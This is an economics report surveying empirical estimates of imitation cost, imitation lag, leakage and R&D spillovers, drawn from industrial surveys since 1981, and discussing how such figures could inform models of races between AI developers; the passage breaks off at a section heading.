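# Empirical estimates of imitation cost and imitation lag, and their use in models of AI races

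## What imitation cost, imitation lag and leakage mean

When one developer makes a technical advance, others usually reach it too, often for less money and after some delay. Since the early 1980s, economists have tried to measure both the saving and the delay. Models of AI competition now need the same estimates, because their results depend on how quickly a developer that is behind can use what the one in front has learned. In this report, the leader is the developer that first reaches a capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later, with or without the leader's help.

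In a hypothetical case, a leader spends 100 units of money and 24 months on an advance. A follower starts work six months after the leader finishes and matches the advance in 17 months for 65 units. The imitation cost ratio is the imitator's full cost divided by the innovator's full cost, here 65/100, or 0.65. The imitation time ratio is the time the imitator takes from starting work to reaching the market, divided by the time the innovator took, here 17/24, or about 0.71. The calendar lag is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same capability level, here 6 + 17 = 23 months.

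Both ratios go back to the economist Edwin Mansfield, whose survey of 48 products found averages close to those in the invented case. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield includes in imitation cost applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, investment in plant and equipment, the start-up of manufacturing and marketing, and the cost of inventing around any patent. He measures imitation time from the start of the imitator's own applied research. The months before a follower hears of the advance and decides to copy it therefore add to the calendar lag but do not affect the time ratio.

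Small changes to the invented case pull the three numbers apart.

| Follower | Cost | Start of work | Months of work | Cost ratio | Time ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 65 | 6 months after the leader finishes | 17 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 23 months |
| Early start | 65 | 12 months before the leader finishes | 17 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 5 months |
| Crash programme | 120 | 6 months after the leader finishes | 8 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 14 months |
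| Parallel project | 105 | 23 months before the leader finishes | 25 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 2 months |

The parallel project copies nothing, and it costs more and takes longer than the leader's. It still has the shortest lag of the four, so anyone who saw only the release dates would mistake it for the best imitator. In practice, the cost and time ratios tend to move together. Mansfield found that products that were expensive to imitate were usually slow to imitate as well. The calendar lag is not tied to the ratios in this way, because it depends so heavily on when the follower began.

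### Three different delays

A rival can't deliberately copy something until it knows about it. The information lag is the time until rivals learn of a decision or how a product works. In a separate study of 100 American firms, published in 1985, Mansfield put it at roughly 12 to 18 months for development decisions and about a year for the detailed workings of a new product or process. A rival that heard of the invented leader's decision after 12 months could begin while the leader was only halfway through, which is the early start in the table. But a rival with the same information might also wait five years or never copy at all, so an information lag at most limits how early deliberate copying can start.

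The calendar lag can differ from one capability level to the next. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives two examples using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored about as high as the best American models had five months earlier. The trend for Chinese models is projected to reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, with a lag of 11 months. Both figures are calendar lags, but the longer one is also a forecast.

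Catch-up time is the time a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes it from the calendar lag. For example, suppose the leader is 10 index points ahead and gains 1.5 points a month, and the follower keeps pace. The follower gains 0.5 points a month from its own research, which is the progress it would make without the leader's knowledge (written *a* in the models). It gains the other point from the leader's knowledge, at a diffusion rate (δ) of 10 percent, meaning that borrowed knowledge closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month. This follower's calendar lag is 10/1.5, or 6.7, months.

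If the leader now halts, the follower's own research still adds 0.5 points a month, but the follower borrows less as the gap shrinks, so it needs about 11 months to catch up. A second follower that made all 1.5 points a month by its own research would also have been 6.7 months behind, but it would catch up in 6.7 months. Because both had the same lag before the halt, we cannot distinguish them from lag data alone.

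*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It estimates the American lead at 4 to 8 months and China's catch-up time at about a year, on the grounds that much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. Both numbers are the group's judgments.

### Leakage and its channels

Economists use the word spillover for any benefit of research that goes to someone other than the firm that paid for it, such as a customer who gets a better product at the old price. Leakage is the narrower case in which a follower uses knowledge produced by the leader without the leader's consent or without full payment. It therefore excludes knowledge licensed at a full fee. Using a freely published paper counts as leakage, even though the leader chose to publish it.

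Publication is the most open channel. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Releasing an open-weight model gives away more than a paper does, because anyone can download the finished product of training, the model's parameters.

Imitators can inspect a product without the leader's cooperation. Engineers take a machine apart, and AI researchers query a model to infer how its makers built it. Sometimes the most useful information is simply that the product exists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory shows that something can be done and others then put a lot of effort into doing it.

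People also carry knowledge between firms when they change employers or talk to each other. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) observed that much engineering know-how is too specialised to publish and that the people most likely to have it often work for a competitor, so engineers have a strong reason to ask one another.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It has no close counterpart in older industries. The follower pays for access, or evades the restrictions on it, and collects answers in bulk. The last channel is theft of code, research notes or trained parameters. Arbel and Tokson argue that models in the networked data centres of private companies are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in classified facilities.

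Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked American research managers to rate ways of learning about a rival's technology from 1 (useless) to 7. For new products, the firm's own independent research scored highest, at 5.00. Reverse engineering scored 4.83, licensing 4.62, hiring the innovator's research staff 4.08 and conversations with its employees 3.64. One manager explained that working out what a competitor had done often helped his firm's other projects. A follower's research budget therefore pays partly for absorbing what the leader knows, so own research and leakage are harder to separate inside a firm than in the arithmetic above.

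### What an imitator of an AI model can skip

Developers build a frontier AI model, one near the limit of current ability, in three broad stages. They first experiment by training many smaller models, generating artificial training data, and testing which ideas still work as the scale grows. They then carry out the final training run, in which the full-size model learns from a very large body of text and other data. After that, they train the model further. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well.

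Most of the computing money goes to the experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and less than 10 percent of that on the final runs of the models it released. They count later training as part of the final run. The share was about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

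These shares suggest how low an imitation cost ratio could go. If a follower knew every result of the leader's experiments, and the leader divided its computing as OpenAI did, the follower could match 100 units of computing with about 10. A follower that used 65 would repeat about three fifths of the exploratory work. Actual followers seem to be far above the minimum, since MiniMax and Z.ai also spent most of their computing budgets on something other than final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs is consistent with skipping some experiments, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

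The work a follower can skip depends on how it learns from the leader. Papers, rumours and the leader's former employees reduce the number of experiments it has to run. With an open-weight model, it can start from someone else's parameters and skip most of the final training run. Stolen parameters would let it skip nearly everything. Distillation replaces part of the work of producing training data. Epoch AI doubts that it can also replace reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, so a follower probably still has to build the environments and run that training itself.

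It is harder for an imitator to save time than money. In Epoch AI's example, a follower that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need about three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

### Why race models need a number for leakage

A race model is a formal description of two or more developers who choose how fast to advance, or how much to spend on precautions, when there is a reward for being ahead. Economists built such models for industrial research in the 1980s. The AI versions add a risk of disaster, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) every developer's research contributes to a risk that all of them share. The same model includes a delay between when a firm attains a capability internally and when outsiders can observe it. During that delay, outsiders cannot inspect or distil the unreleased product,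 but the capability can still leak through departing staff or theft.

Leakage can change the outcome of a race by lowering the reward for being first. Mansfield cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that a firm has little reason to innovate if others can copy the result at far lower cost. The effect is weaker than this argument suggests, because the firms in Mansfield's survey kept innovating even though imitation was fairly cheap, mostly in the belief that the product would be profitable even after imitators arrived. Levin and colleagues also point out that easy learning spares rivals from duplicating work and can make their research more productive, so more leakage may slow or speed up progress overall.

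Leakage also shortens any lead that the leader could use to work on safety. The AI Futures Project treats the American lead as time in which the United States could slow down, study the risks of its systems, and speed up again if China drew close. A catch-up time of a year would leave useful time for this, but two months would leave almost none. Leakage may, however, make the follower behave more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had about 170 pairs of participants play a simplified race, and found that falling behind led them to develop less safely. If companies behave like those participants, leakage that keeps a follower close removes one of its reasons to cut corners, but also brings the leader closer to falling behind.

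Leakage lets a follower stay close to the leader with few resources. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader, a share calculated from assumed inputs. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who accelerates may simply speed up its competitors too. Epoch AI is more sceptical. It notes that leading laboratories also copy from followers, and it doubts that copying and distillation together make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

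### Three explanations of a short lag

A short lag does not prove leakage. The follower may have used the leader's knowledge, or it may have been doing parallel work and been about to reach the same result anyway. The advance may also have become cheaper for everyone through better chips and algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

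OpenAI's o1 shows how hard it is to separate leakage from independent progress. Released in September 2024, it was the company's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's release leaked a single fact, that the approach worked at scale, and that competitors redirected their efforts in response even though OpenAI had disclosed little about its methods. But they also say that researchers had long speculated about this approach, so competitors may have been developing it in parallel. Epoch AI adds that some of the laboratories that followed o1 used several times less training computation. Either copying or algorithmic progress could explain that saving.

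If a follower stays close to the leader because of leakage, tighter security widens the lead, and a leader that slows down also slows the follower. Neither is true if the follower is doing parallel work. If costs are falling for everyone, the follower will soon reach today's frontier however well the leader protects its secrets, and the follower's access to chips matters more than the leader's security.

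The invented case has the same ambiguity. The follower paid 35 units less than the leader, but the midpoint of its project came 26.5 months later. If the cost of such research fell by about 18 percent a year for everybody, that alone would bring 100 units down to 65, with no leakage. If costs fell more slowly, so that a developer working from scratch at the follower's date would have paid 80, then 20 units of the saving came from falling costs and 15 from leakage. Similarly, a follower that finished 23 months behind the leader, but would have finished 36 months behind without leakage, gained 13 months from it. Company accounts and release dates can supply the 65 units and the 23 months, but a leakage parameter also depends on the 80 units and the 36 months, which describe a project that never took place.

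## Firm surveys of imitation cost and time, 1981 to 2002

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first attempt to measure the cost of imitation, the survey that produced the averages of 0.65 and 0.70 in the previous section. They collected figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Mansfield explains that they picked the firms more or less at random from the major ones in the north-eastern United States, and picked the products the same way from those the firms had recently introduced. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products, so the figures for those are based on actual copies. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated how much a copy would cost and how long it would take.

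Individual products varied widely around the averages. About half had a cost ratio below 0.40 or above 0.90, and about half had a time ratio below 0.40 or above 1.00. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, attributes much of the variation in cost to the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, whether the product was a drug subject to federal regulation, and whether it was a new use for an existing material that another firm had patented. The research share probably matters because an imitator can skip some of the innovator's research but still has to build its own plant.

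For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the copy was no better than the original. In many of these cases the innovator had a technological advantage over its rivals, often because of know-how, the detailed technical knowledge that a firm builds up by developing and making related products. Patents do not disclose this knowledge, and potential imitators have trouble acquiring it, at least for a while. A follower with a full description of the leader's product may therefore still be far from able to make it.

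These expensive copies are also a reason not to treat the cost ratio as a measure of leakage. Suppose the leader spent 100 units developing a product, and its example cut the cost for an imitator with little know-how from 150 units to 100. The ratio would be 1.00, even though leakage saved the imitator a third of the cost. The survey did not record what imitators would have spent on their own.

Among successful products that had been on sale for at least four years, those that were relatively cheap to copy, as measured by the ratio, seemed more likely to have attracted an imitator within four years.

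### Plant, marketing and theft

Mansfield and his colleagues covered only legal imitation, and they counted the whole cost of bringing a copy to market. The ratio would be different for a follower that steals the design, or for a product that needs no factory. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988) allows a rough estimate of the difference, because it reports how 50 American firms divided their spending on new products introduced in 1985. They spent 18 percent on applied research, 8 percent on product specifications, 17 percent on the prototype or pilot plant, 23 percent on tooling, equipment and facilities, 17 percent on manufacturing start-up and 17 percent on marketing start-up. Technical work through the prototype made up only 43 percent.

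The two studies covered different firms, so combining them is only illustrative, and the result depends on where imitators saved money. For every 100 units the innovator spent, 43 went to technical work and 57 to plant, start-up and marketing, while the imitator spent 65 in total. If the imitator also spent 57 on plant, start-up and marketing, it had 8 left for technical work. If it saved 35 percent at every stage, it spent 28 on technical work.

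| Product and method of copying | Cost ratio if legal imitators save only on technical work | Cost ratio if legal imitators save equally at every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Factory product, legal copy | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Software, legal copy | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Factory product, stolen design | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Software, stolen | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The software rows exclude tooling, plant and manufacturing start-up costs for both firms. The theft rows set the imitator's cost for all technical work at zero and exclude the cost of the theft itself.

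Theft lowers the cost of imitation less for a factory product than for software, because someone who steals the design of a machine still has to build the plant. With a finished program, the thief has to pay only for marketing, and not even for that if the program is for their own use. A stolen AI model is more like the program, although the thief would need chips to run it. A model of an AI race that includes theft therefore needs a ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost much lower than 0.65, which may be somewhat high even for legal copying of software.

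### The Yale survey

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed research managers at publicly traded firms about imitation in more than a hundred manufacturing industries. The questionnaire, usually called the Yale survey, received 650 replies covering 130 lines of business, a response rate of 41.6 percent. The managers described what was typical in their industry so that they did not have to reveal their own firm's practices. They estimated what it would cost to duplicate a rival's innovation well enough to have a significant impact on the market, as a percentage of the rival's research and development (R&D) cost. Mansfield's ratio also includes plant and marketing costs.

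The table gives the results for new products. The last two columns count the lines of business in which duplication was especially hard, including those whose managers thought nobody could duplicate the product in time.

| New product | Median cost (share of innovator's R&D cost) | Median time | Cost over 100 percent, or timely copying impossible | Time over three years, or timely copying impossible |
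|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100 percent | 1–3 years | 33 percent of lines | 44 percent of lines |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75 percent | 1–3 years | 9 percent | 12 percent |
| Typical, patented | 51–75 percent | 1–3 years | 9 percent | 10 percent |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50 percent | 6–12 months | 4 percent | 4 percent |

Results for new manufacturing processes were much the same. If the managers were comparing one firm's R&D with another's, imitators still did a good deal of technical work themselves. Even the category that was cheapest to imitate has a median of 26 to 50 percent, but if imitators saved only on technical work, the calculation gives 8/43, or 19 percent. This suggests that imitators saved at the later stages too, and that the right-hand column of the earlier table is the better guide.

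An important AI advance without patent protection would presumably belong with the major unpatented products, which take one to three years to imitate at 51 to 75 percent of the leader's R&D cost. The cost range is narrow enough to be of some use in a race model, but the time range is too wide for a race in which leads last months.

Managers in the same industry disagreed so much about imitation costs that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 percent level. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the cost ratio of the industry most like AI to AI itself. Managers agreed more about imitation time, and the differences between industries were significant for all but one type of innovation.

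The managers also thought that, in the median line of business, only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation and only six to ten a typical one. Even where duplication was quick and cheap, the leader could profit from its head start. Levin and colleagues found at most a very weak correlation (below 0.15) between the cost or time of imitation and the value managers placed on lead time or learning through production.

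### What patents add to the cost

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner asked firms how much patents had raised the cost of imitating their products. The median answer for patented products was 11 percent. For unpatented products, firms thought a patent would have added about 6 percent. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the innovator had kept the essential information secret and a patent would have disclosed some of it.

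Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of about 30 percent for prescription drugs, 10 percent for chemicals, and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Without a patent, an imitator could often work out the composition of a new drug quickly and cheaply. Mansfield reports that, among 33 products from all four industries, the increase was below 20 percent for 23, between 20 and 49 percent for four, and at least 100 percent for six.

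Imitators copied 60 percent of the patented, successful innovations within four years of their introduction. Firms believed that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield cites Du Pont's nylon as an innovation that would have been extremely difficult to imitate legally.

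The Yale survey found larger effects than Mansfield's, though both found that patents protect the same industries best. In the Yale survey, patents added about 40 percentage points to the cost of duplicating a new drug, 25 to 30 points for chemical products, and 7 to 15 points for electronics. These are points of the innovator's R&D cost, while Mansfield's figures are percentage increases in the imitator's cost. If imitation costs 65 percent as much as innovation, a 10 percent increase adds only about 6 points, so the gap between the surveys is wider than a direct comparison of the figures would show. Levin and colleagues quote the 1981 result for chemicals as 20 points, but Mansfield's summary puts it at about 10 percent.

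Levin and colleagues think patents work best in chemistry because it is easy to show that a rival has used the same molecule. It is much harder to show that components of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way. An AI training method seems more like a machine than a molecule in this respect. But complexity can protect a product even where patents are weak. Patents were ineffective for guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery, yet these products were very expensive to duplicate, presumably because they were so hard to reverse-engineer.

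### Why an information lag is not an imitation lag

Mansfield's 1985 study of how rapidly new industrial technology leaks out found that information about how a new product works leaks out in about a year. A follower needs longer than that to catch up, because it still has to repeat some of the research, build a prototype and plant, and bring the product to market.

Levin and colleagues compared how long rivals took to learn about a new product with how long they took to duplicate it. In all but one of the ten industries Mansfield surveyed, the median respondent said that rivals understood a new product after six to twelve months. The managers in the Yale survey usually said that duplicating a major innovation took one to three years. If they were counting from the innovator's launch, learning the details accounted for only the first part of that delay. A typical unpatented product took six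 to twelve months to duplicate, about as long as rivals took to learn its details, so for simple products the information may have been most of what a copier needed.

A race model that uses the one-year figure as its imitation lag could therefore show the follower catching up a year or two too early after a major advance.

### Building on outside technology in Japan and the United States

Mansfield's 1988 study comes closer to the comparison needed for a leakage estimate because it compares projects within the same firm. He matched 30 Japanese firms with 30 American firms of similar size in the chemical, machinery, and electrical equipment and instruments industries. Each firm reported the average time and money it had spent on new products between 1975 and 1985, with separate figures for products based mainly on its own technology and products based mainly on technology from outside the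 firm.

Japanese firms took about 25 percent less time and spent about 50 percent less money when they built on outside technology than when they used their own. American firms saved almost no time or money overall. They saved during development, but bringing the product to market cost about as much as it did for their own inventions and took longer. Mansfield attributes the difference between the countries partly to how firms handled products that resembled someone else's. Japanese firms were more likely to adapt the product technically and make it much cheaper to produce, while American firms spent heavily on positioning it in the market.

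How much a follower gains from outside knowledge therefore depends on the follower as well as on the technology. Two followers of the same leader could have quite different diffusion rates, and a race model with a single rate for everyone would leave out this difference. The 50 percent saving measures leakage only imperfectly, because outside technology includes technology that a firm licensed or bought, and firms may have used outside technology for the easier projects.

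The study also found that half of the major potential users of industrial robots had adopted them after about eight years in four Japanese industries, compared with about 12 years in ten American ones. In Mansfield's statistical model, Japan's later start accounted for all of its faster rate, because Japanese firms could learn from others' earlier experience. These firms were adopting robots rather than imitating them, but a follower that copies a product could easily look like a better imitator for the same reason.

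### Secrecy, lead time and the Carnegie Mellon surveys

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, revisited the Yale survey's questions about how firms protect their innovations. They received answers from 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994. Managers gave the percentage of their innovations for which each method had been effective, instead of rating it from 1 to 7 as in the Yale survey. They reported that secrecy and lead time were each effective for just over half of product innovations, and that patents were the least effective of the main methods.

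In the Yale survey, managers rated secrecy the least effective way of protecting new products. To check whether opinion had changed, Cohen and colleagues dropped the smaller firms from their sample and compared 33 industries defined the same way in both surveys. Secrecy ranked first or second for product innovations in none of these industries in the Yale survey and in 24 of them in 1994. The two surveys used different scales, but 236 firms in a 1995 National Science Foundation pilot survey, which used a scale much like Yale's, also rated secrecy well above patents. Firms had also become more worried about disclosure. When asked about the last invention they had chosen not to patent, 24 percent said their main reason was the information a patent would reveal.

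These answers are hard to convert into a rate of leakage. A firm that calls secrecy effective means it kept its competitive advantage, but rivals may still have learned a good deal. The percentages also give a trivial innovation the same weight as one that makes most of a firm's profit. *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*, which uses the same survey, treats information flows between rivals and a firm's ability to protect its profits as separate quantities. Race models also need to treat them separately, because the speed at which a follower learns and the leader's reward for being first can change independently.

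*R&D spillovers, patents and the incentives to innovate* (Cohen, Goto and colleagues, 2002) used national surveys to compare Japan with the United States. It found that more research knowledge passed between firms in the same industry in Japan, and that Japanese innovators kept less of the return. Patents also did more to spread information among rivals in Japan. The savings that Mansfield found may therefore also reflect Japanese firms having more information to work with, as well as more skill in using it. But the two studies cover different things, since much of the outside technology that Japanese firms used came from the West rather than from other Japanese firms.

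### How reliable the answers are

Firms can look up their own costs but often have to guess at their rivals'. Mansfield's 1988 study happens to show how much such guesses can differ. In it, 50 Japanese and 75 American firms estimated how much longer American innovators took than Japanese ones. The American firms estimated 6 percent and the Japanese firms 18 percent. In electrical equipment, the estimates were 3 and 42 percent, respectively. The data on outside technology avoid this problem because each firm reported only on itself.

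In the 1981 survey, the estimated ratios of imitation cost to innovation cost may be too high for the 14 uncopied products, because an innovator may well overrate the difficulty of copying its own work. If those 14 estimates averaged 0.90, the 34 copied products must have averaged about 0.55 to give the overall mean of 0.65. The ratio for copied products might be nearer 0.5 than 0.65, but there is no way to tell from the averages. Dropping the 14 could make the overall estimate too low, since some of them may have had no imitators because they were expensive to copy.

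In a comment published with the Yale survey, the economist Zvi Griliches doubted that a rating of 5 from one manager meant the same as a 5 from another. He found real differences between industries in the answers about how well patents worked, but hardly any in those about secrecy and learning. Inconsistent ratings are less of a problem for the questions on cost and time, where managers chose between ranges of percentages or months.

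All of these surveys leave out some failures. The 60 percent figure covers only successful patented products, and the 34 imitators exclude firms that tried to copy a product and gave up. Counting what those firms spent would raise the expected cost of imitation. The economist Richard Gilbert, also commenting on the Yale survey, pointed out that it could not include competitors that had already failed. Levin and colleagues acknowledged that the survey underrepresented small start-ups, which matters for AI because several leading developers began as start-ups.

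The surveys are also old, and they cover manufacturing. When Mansfield reviewed the subject in the 1990s, he still relied on the 1981 figures for the speed of imitation and the effect of patents. No later survey appears to have repeated his product-by-product measurement of cost. In 2020, researchers in Japan asked questions about imitation time comparable to those in a survey about 25 years earlier. They found that rivals took considerably longer than before to introduce a competing product, but firms kept less of the profit from their innovations. If imitation times can change that much within one country's manufacturing, the Yale figures of one to three years are weak evidence about AI developers in 2026.

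## Social and private returns to research as a measure of spillover size

Besides surveying firms about what it costs to copy a product, economists have studied who benefits from research. The private rate of return is the yearly percentage that a firm earns on its spending on an innovation. The social rate of return counts everyone's gains and costs, including those of customers and rivals. If the social return is much higher than the private one, a large part of the benefit goes to someone other than the innovator. The difference may not measure leakage to rivals, though, because it also includes customers' gains.

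### The 1977 case studies

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1977), in *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations*, made the first such estimates for industries other than agriculture. They studied 17 innovations, most of routine importance. Mansfield (1996) explained the method step by step in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations Based on the Advanced Technology Program*.

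Suppose a firm invents a metal that makes household appliances cheaper to produce. The inventor keeps part of the saving through the price it charges for the metal. Appliance makers compete with each other, so they pass the rest on to their customers. On a graph of price against quantity, the supply curve for appliances drops from the old price, P₁, to the new price, P₂. The area under the demand curve between the two supply curves is the gain to buyers:

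(P₁ − P₂) × Q₂ × (1 − ½Kn)

Q₂ is the quantity sold at the new price, K is the price cut divided by the new price, and n measures how strongly demand responds to price. The last bracket is a small correction for people who buy only because the price has fallen and so gain less than the full price cut.

Buyers gain $19.8 million a year if the price falls from $102 to $100, n is 1, and firms sell 10 million appliances a year at the new price. The researchers add the inventor's profit and the profits of any imitators that sell the same metal, then subtract the profits that firms would have made on the metal it displaces. If the inventor earns $10 million, imitators earn $2 million and the displaced metal would have earned $3 million, the social gain is $28.8 million a year, and the imitators' $2 million is the only part that comes directly from imitation.

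The researchers repeated this for each year and deducted the costs, including a share of the innovator's failed projects. The social rate of return is the interest rate at which the discounted gains equal the discounted costs. The private rate comes from the same calculation on the innovator's own cash flow. The National Science Foundation then paid two consultancies to repeat the work on new samples.

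| Study | Innovations | Median social return | Median private return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues | 17 | 56 percent | 25 percent |
| Nathan Associates | 20 | 70 percent | 36 percent |
| Foster Associates | 20 | 99 percent | 24 percent |

Mansfield chose the innovations at random from those the cooperating firms had recently carried out. Many had low or negative private returns, but their social returns still tended to be high.

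The 1977 study also considered whether another firm would have developed the same innovation anyway. In most cases, interviews with the innovator and its competitors suggested that nobody else had been working on something similar. For one product, another firm had been, and it succeeded later. In that case, the researchers counted only the benefits between the two firms' successes, assuming that the second firm would have finished when it did regardless of the first. This assumption rules out leakage between the two firms. Mansfield calls the assumption realistic but perhaps somewhat conservative.

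The history of reasoning models suggests that parallel work of this kind is much more common at the AI frontier. If an advance is worth 10 units a month to the world and a rival would have made it independently four months later, the leader's contribution is 40 units, however long people use the advance. The social return on a leading laboratory's research could therefore be far below 56 percent, even if everything it learned leaked immediately.

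### Turning the gap into a leakage rate

The simplest estimate of spillover size divides the gap between the social and private returns by the social return. For Mansfield's sample this is (56 − 25)/56, or 55 percent, which suggests that more than half of the gain goes to people other than the innovator. A modeller might then assume that followers obtain 55 percent of whatever the leader discovers.

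Even the 55 percent figure is unreliable, because it compares rates of return rather than amounts of money. Suppose an innovation costs 100 units upfront and then yields constant annual gains. If the gains last forever, a private return of 25 percent and a social return of 56 percent mean gains of 25 and 56 units a year, so 55 percent of the social gain goes to others. If they last five years, the same returns require gains of about 37 and 63 units a year, and only 41 percent goes to others. The two medians may also come from different innovations.

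A bigger problem is that much of the gain the innovator does not keep goes to customers through lower prices, which is a spillover but not leakage. Subtracting the customers' share would not solve this, because copying by rivals may have caused the lower prices. In each hypothetical case below, the total gain in a typical year is 56 units, of which the innovator keeps 25.

| Hypothetical case | Gain to customers | Profit to imitators | First copy appears |
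|---|---|---|---|
| Innovator sells cheaply to build a large market | 31 | 0 | Never |
| Rivals copy and compete their own profits away | 31 | 0 | After 6 months |
| Rivals copy and keep prices high | 0 | 31 | After 5 years |

The top row has no leakage to rivals. The middle row has the fastest leakage, but the money is divided the same way as in the top row. Judging leakage by imitators' profits would suggest that the bottom row has the most, even though copying there took ten times as long as in the middle row.

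Three of the four new manufacturing processes in the 1977 sample had no apparent effect on prices, and other firms imitated them at nominal cost. The whole gap between social and private returns therefore consisted of the imitators' savings, with no gains to customers. But the size of that gap would still depend on how much of the industry's output the imitators produced. If a firm with a fifth of its industry's output cuts its costs by $10 million and everyone else copies the process, the others save $40 million, which is 80 percent of the total savings. If the firm had half the output, the others' share would be 50 percent, even if copying were just as fast and complete.

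Mansfield found that the gap between social and private returns tended to be larger for more important innovations and for those that competitors could imitate cheaply. A simple model explained about two-thirds of the variation in the gap among the product innovations, and a patent made little or no difference once he held the cost of imitation constant. This is the best evidence that the gap partly reflects leakage, but it rests on about 20 innovations from half a century ago. None of them passed on knowledge that led directly to innovations in other industries, so we can't use the sample to estimate how much that kind of leakage would add to the gap.

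### Separating knowledge from lost business

Statistical studies of many firms can look for the effects of knowledge itself, but they face a different difficulty, because one company's research can help another by teaching it something or hurt it by taking its customers. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated these effects by measuring separately how close firms are in technology and in the markets where they sell.

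For technology, they took the share of each firm's patents in each of several hundred patent classes and compared the shares of every pair of firms, i and j:

closeness = Σ(Tᵢ × Tⱼ) / √(ΣTᵢ² × ΣTⱼ²)

Here T is a firm's share of patents in a class, and the sums run over all the classes. The score is 1 for firms with identical shares and 0 for firms with no class in common. A firm with half its patents in batteries and half in motors scores 0.71 against a firm that patents only batteries. The same formula, applied to shares of sales in different industries, measures how close two firms are in product markets.

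For each firm, they then totaled the accumulated research spending of all the other firms twice, weighting it first by closeness in technology and then by closeness in markets. If firms become more productive when their technological neighbours do more research, that is evidence of a knowledge spillover. If their stock-market value falls when firms in the same markets do more research, that is evidence of lost business. To check that the research was the cause, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

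Spillovers turned out to be much larger than the losses to rivals. The data covered listed American firms up to 2001, and the estimated returns were 55 percent for society and about 21 percent for the firm. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the work to 2015 and nearly tripled the number of firms, to 1,985. They put the social return at 57.7 percent and the private return at 13.6 percent:

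social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6 percent

The figure 2.345 is the median ratio of a firm's output to its accumulated research. A firm's output rises by 0.015 percent when its own accumulated research grows by 1 percent, and by 0.231 percent when the research of its technological neighbours grows by 1 percent. Its market value falls by 0.086 percent when its product-market rivals do 1 percent more research. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of that fall reflects lost output rather than lower prices.

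Multiplying out the terms shows that the firm's own productivity accounts for 3.5 points of both the private and the social return. The other 10 points of the private return are business taken from rivals, which the social return leaves out because one firm's gain is another's loss. The other 54 points of the social return are knowledge spillovers. The gap between the two returns is therefore 44 points, the 54 points of spillovers minus the 10 points taken from rivals. In these data the gap understates spillovers, while in the case studies it overstates them because it includes customers' gains.

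The 54 points come closer to measuring leakage than anything in the case studies, but they can also include other effects. A firm that buys better components from a technologically close supplier may become more productive without learning anything. Firms in the same field also share good and bad luck. When Lucking and colleagues used only the differences in research spending that came from tax changes, the apparent effect of technologically close firms' research on a firm's market value fell by about two-thirds, probably because good news for a whole field had been raising both its value and its research. The effect on productivity, which the 54 points depend on, did not shrink.

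This method would be hard to apply to the leading AI developers. It works because many firms share a technology without sharing customers, or the reverse, and the correlation between the two research totals across the sample was only 0.43. The few leading laboratories train similar models and sell them to the same customers, so there would be almost no variation to distinguish the effect of learning from the effect of lost business.

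Spillovers may also be uneven between large and small firms. Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms has a lower social return, because these firms work more in technological niches. Dyevre (2023) found that smaller firms gain more productivity than large ones from publicly funded research. If the same holds for private AI research, which is less open than publicly funded research, more knowledge would flow from large developers to small ones than the other way.

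The data also contain a hint of racing. Firms spent more on research, relative to their sales, when their product-market rivals did more of it, and this response grew stronger after 1995. But the response was small. The estimated coefficient was 0.054, so ten percent more research by rivals went with only about half a percent more by the firm itself.

### What a race model can take from the gap

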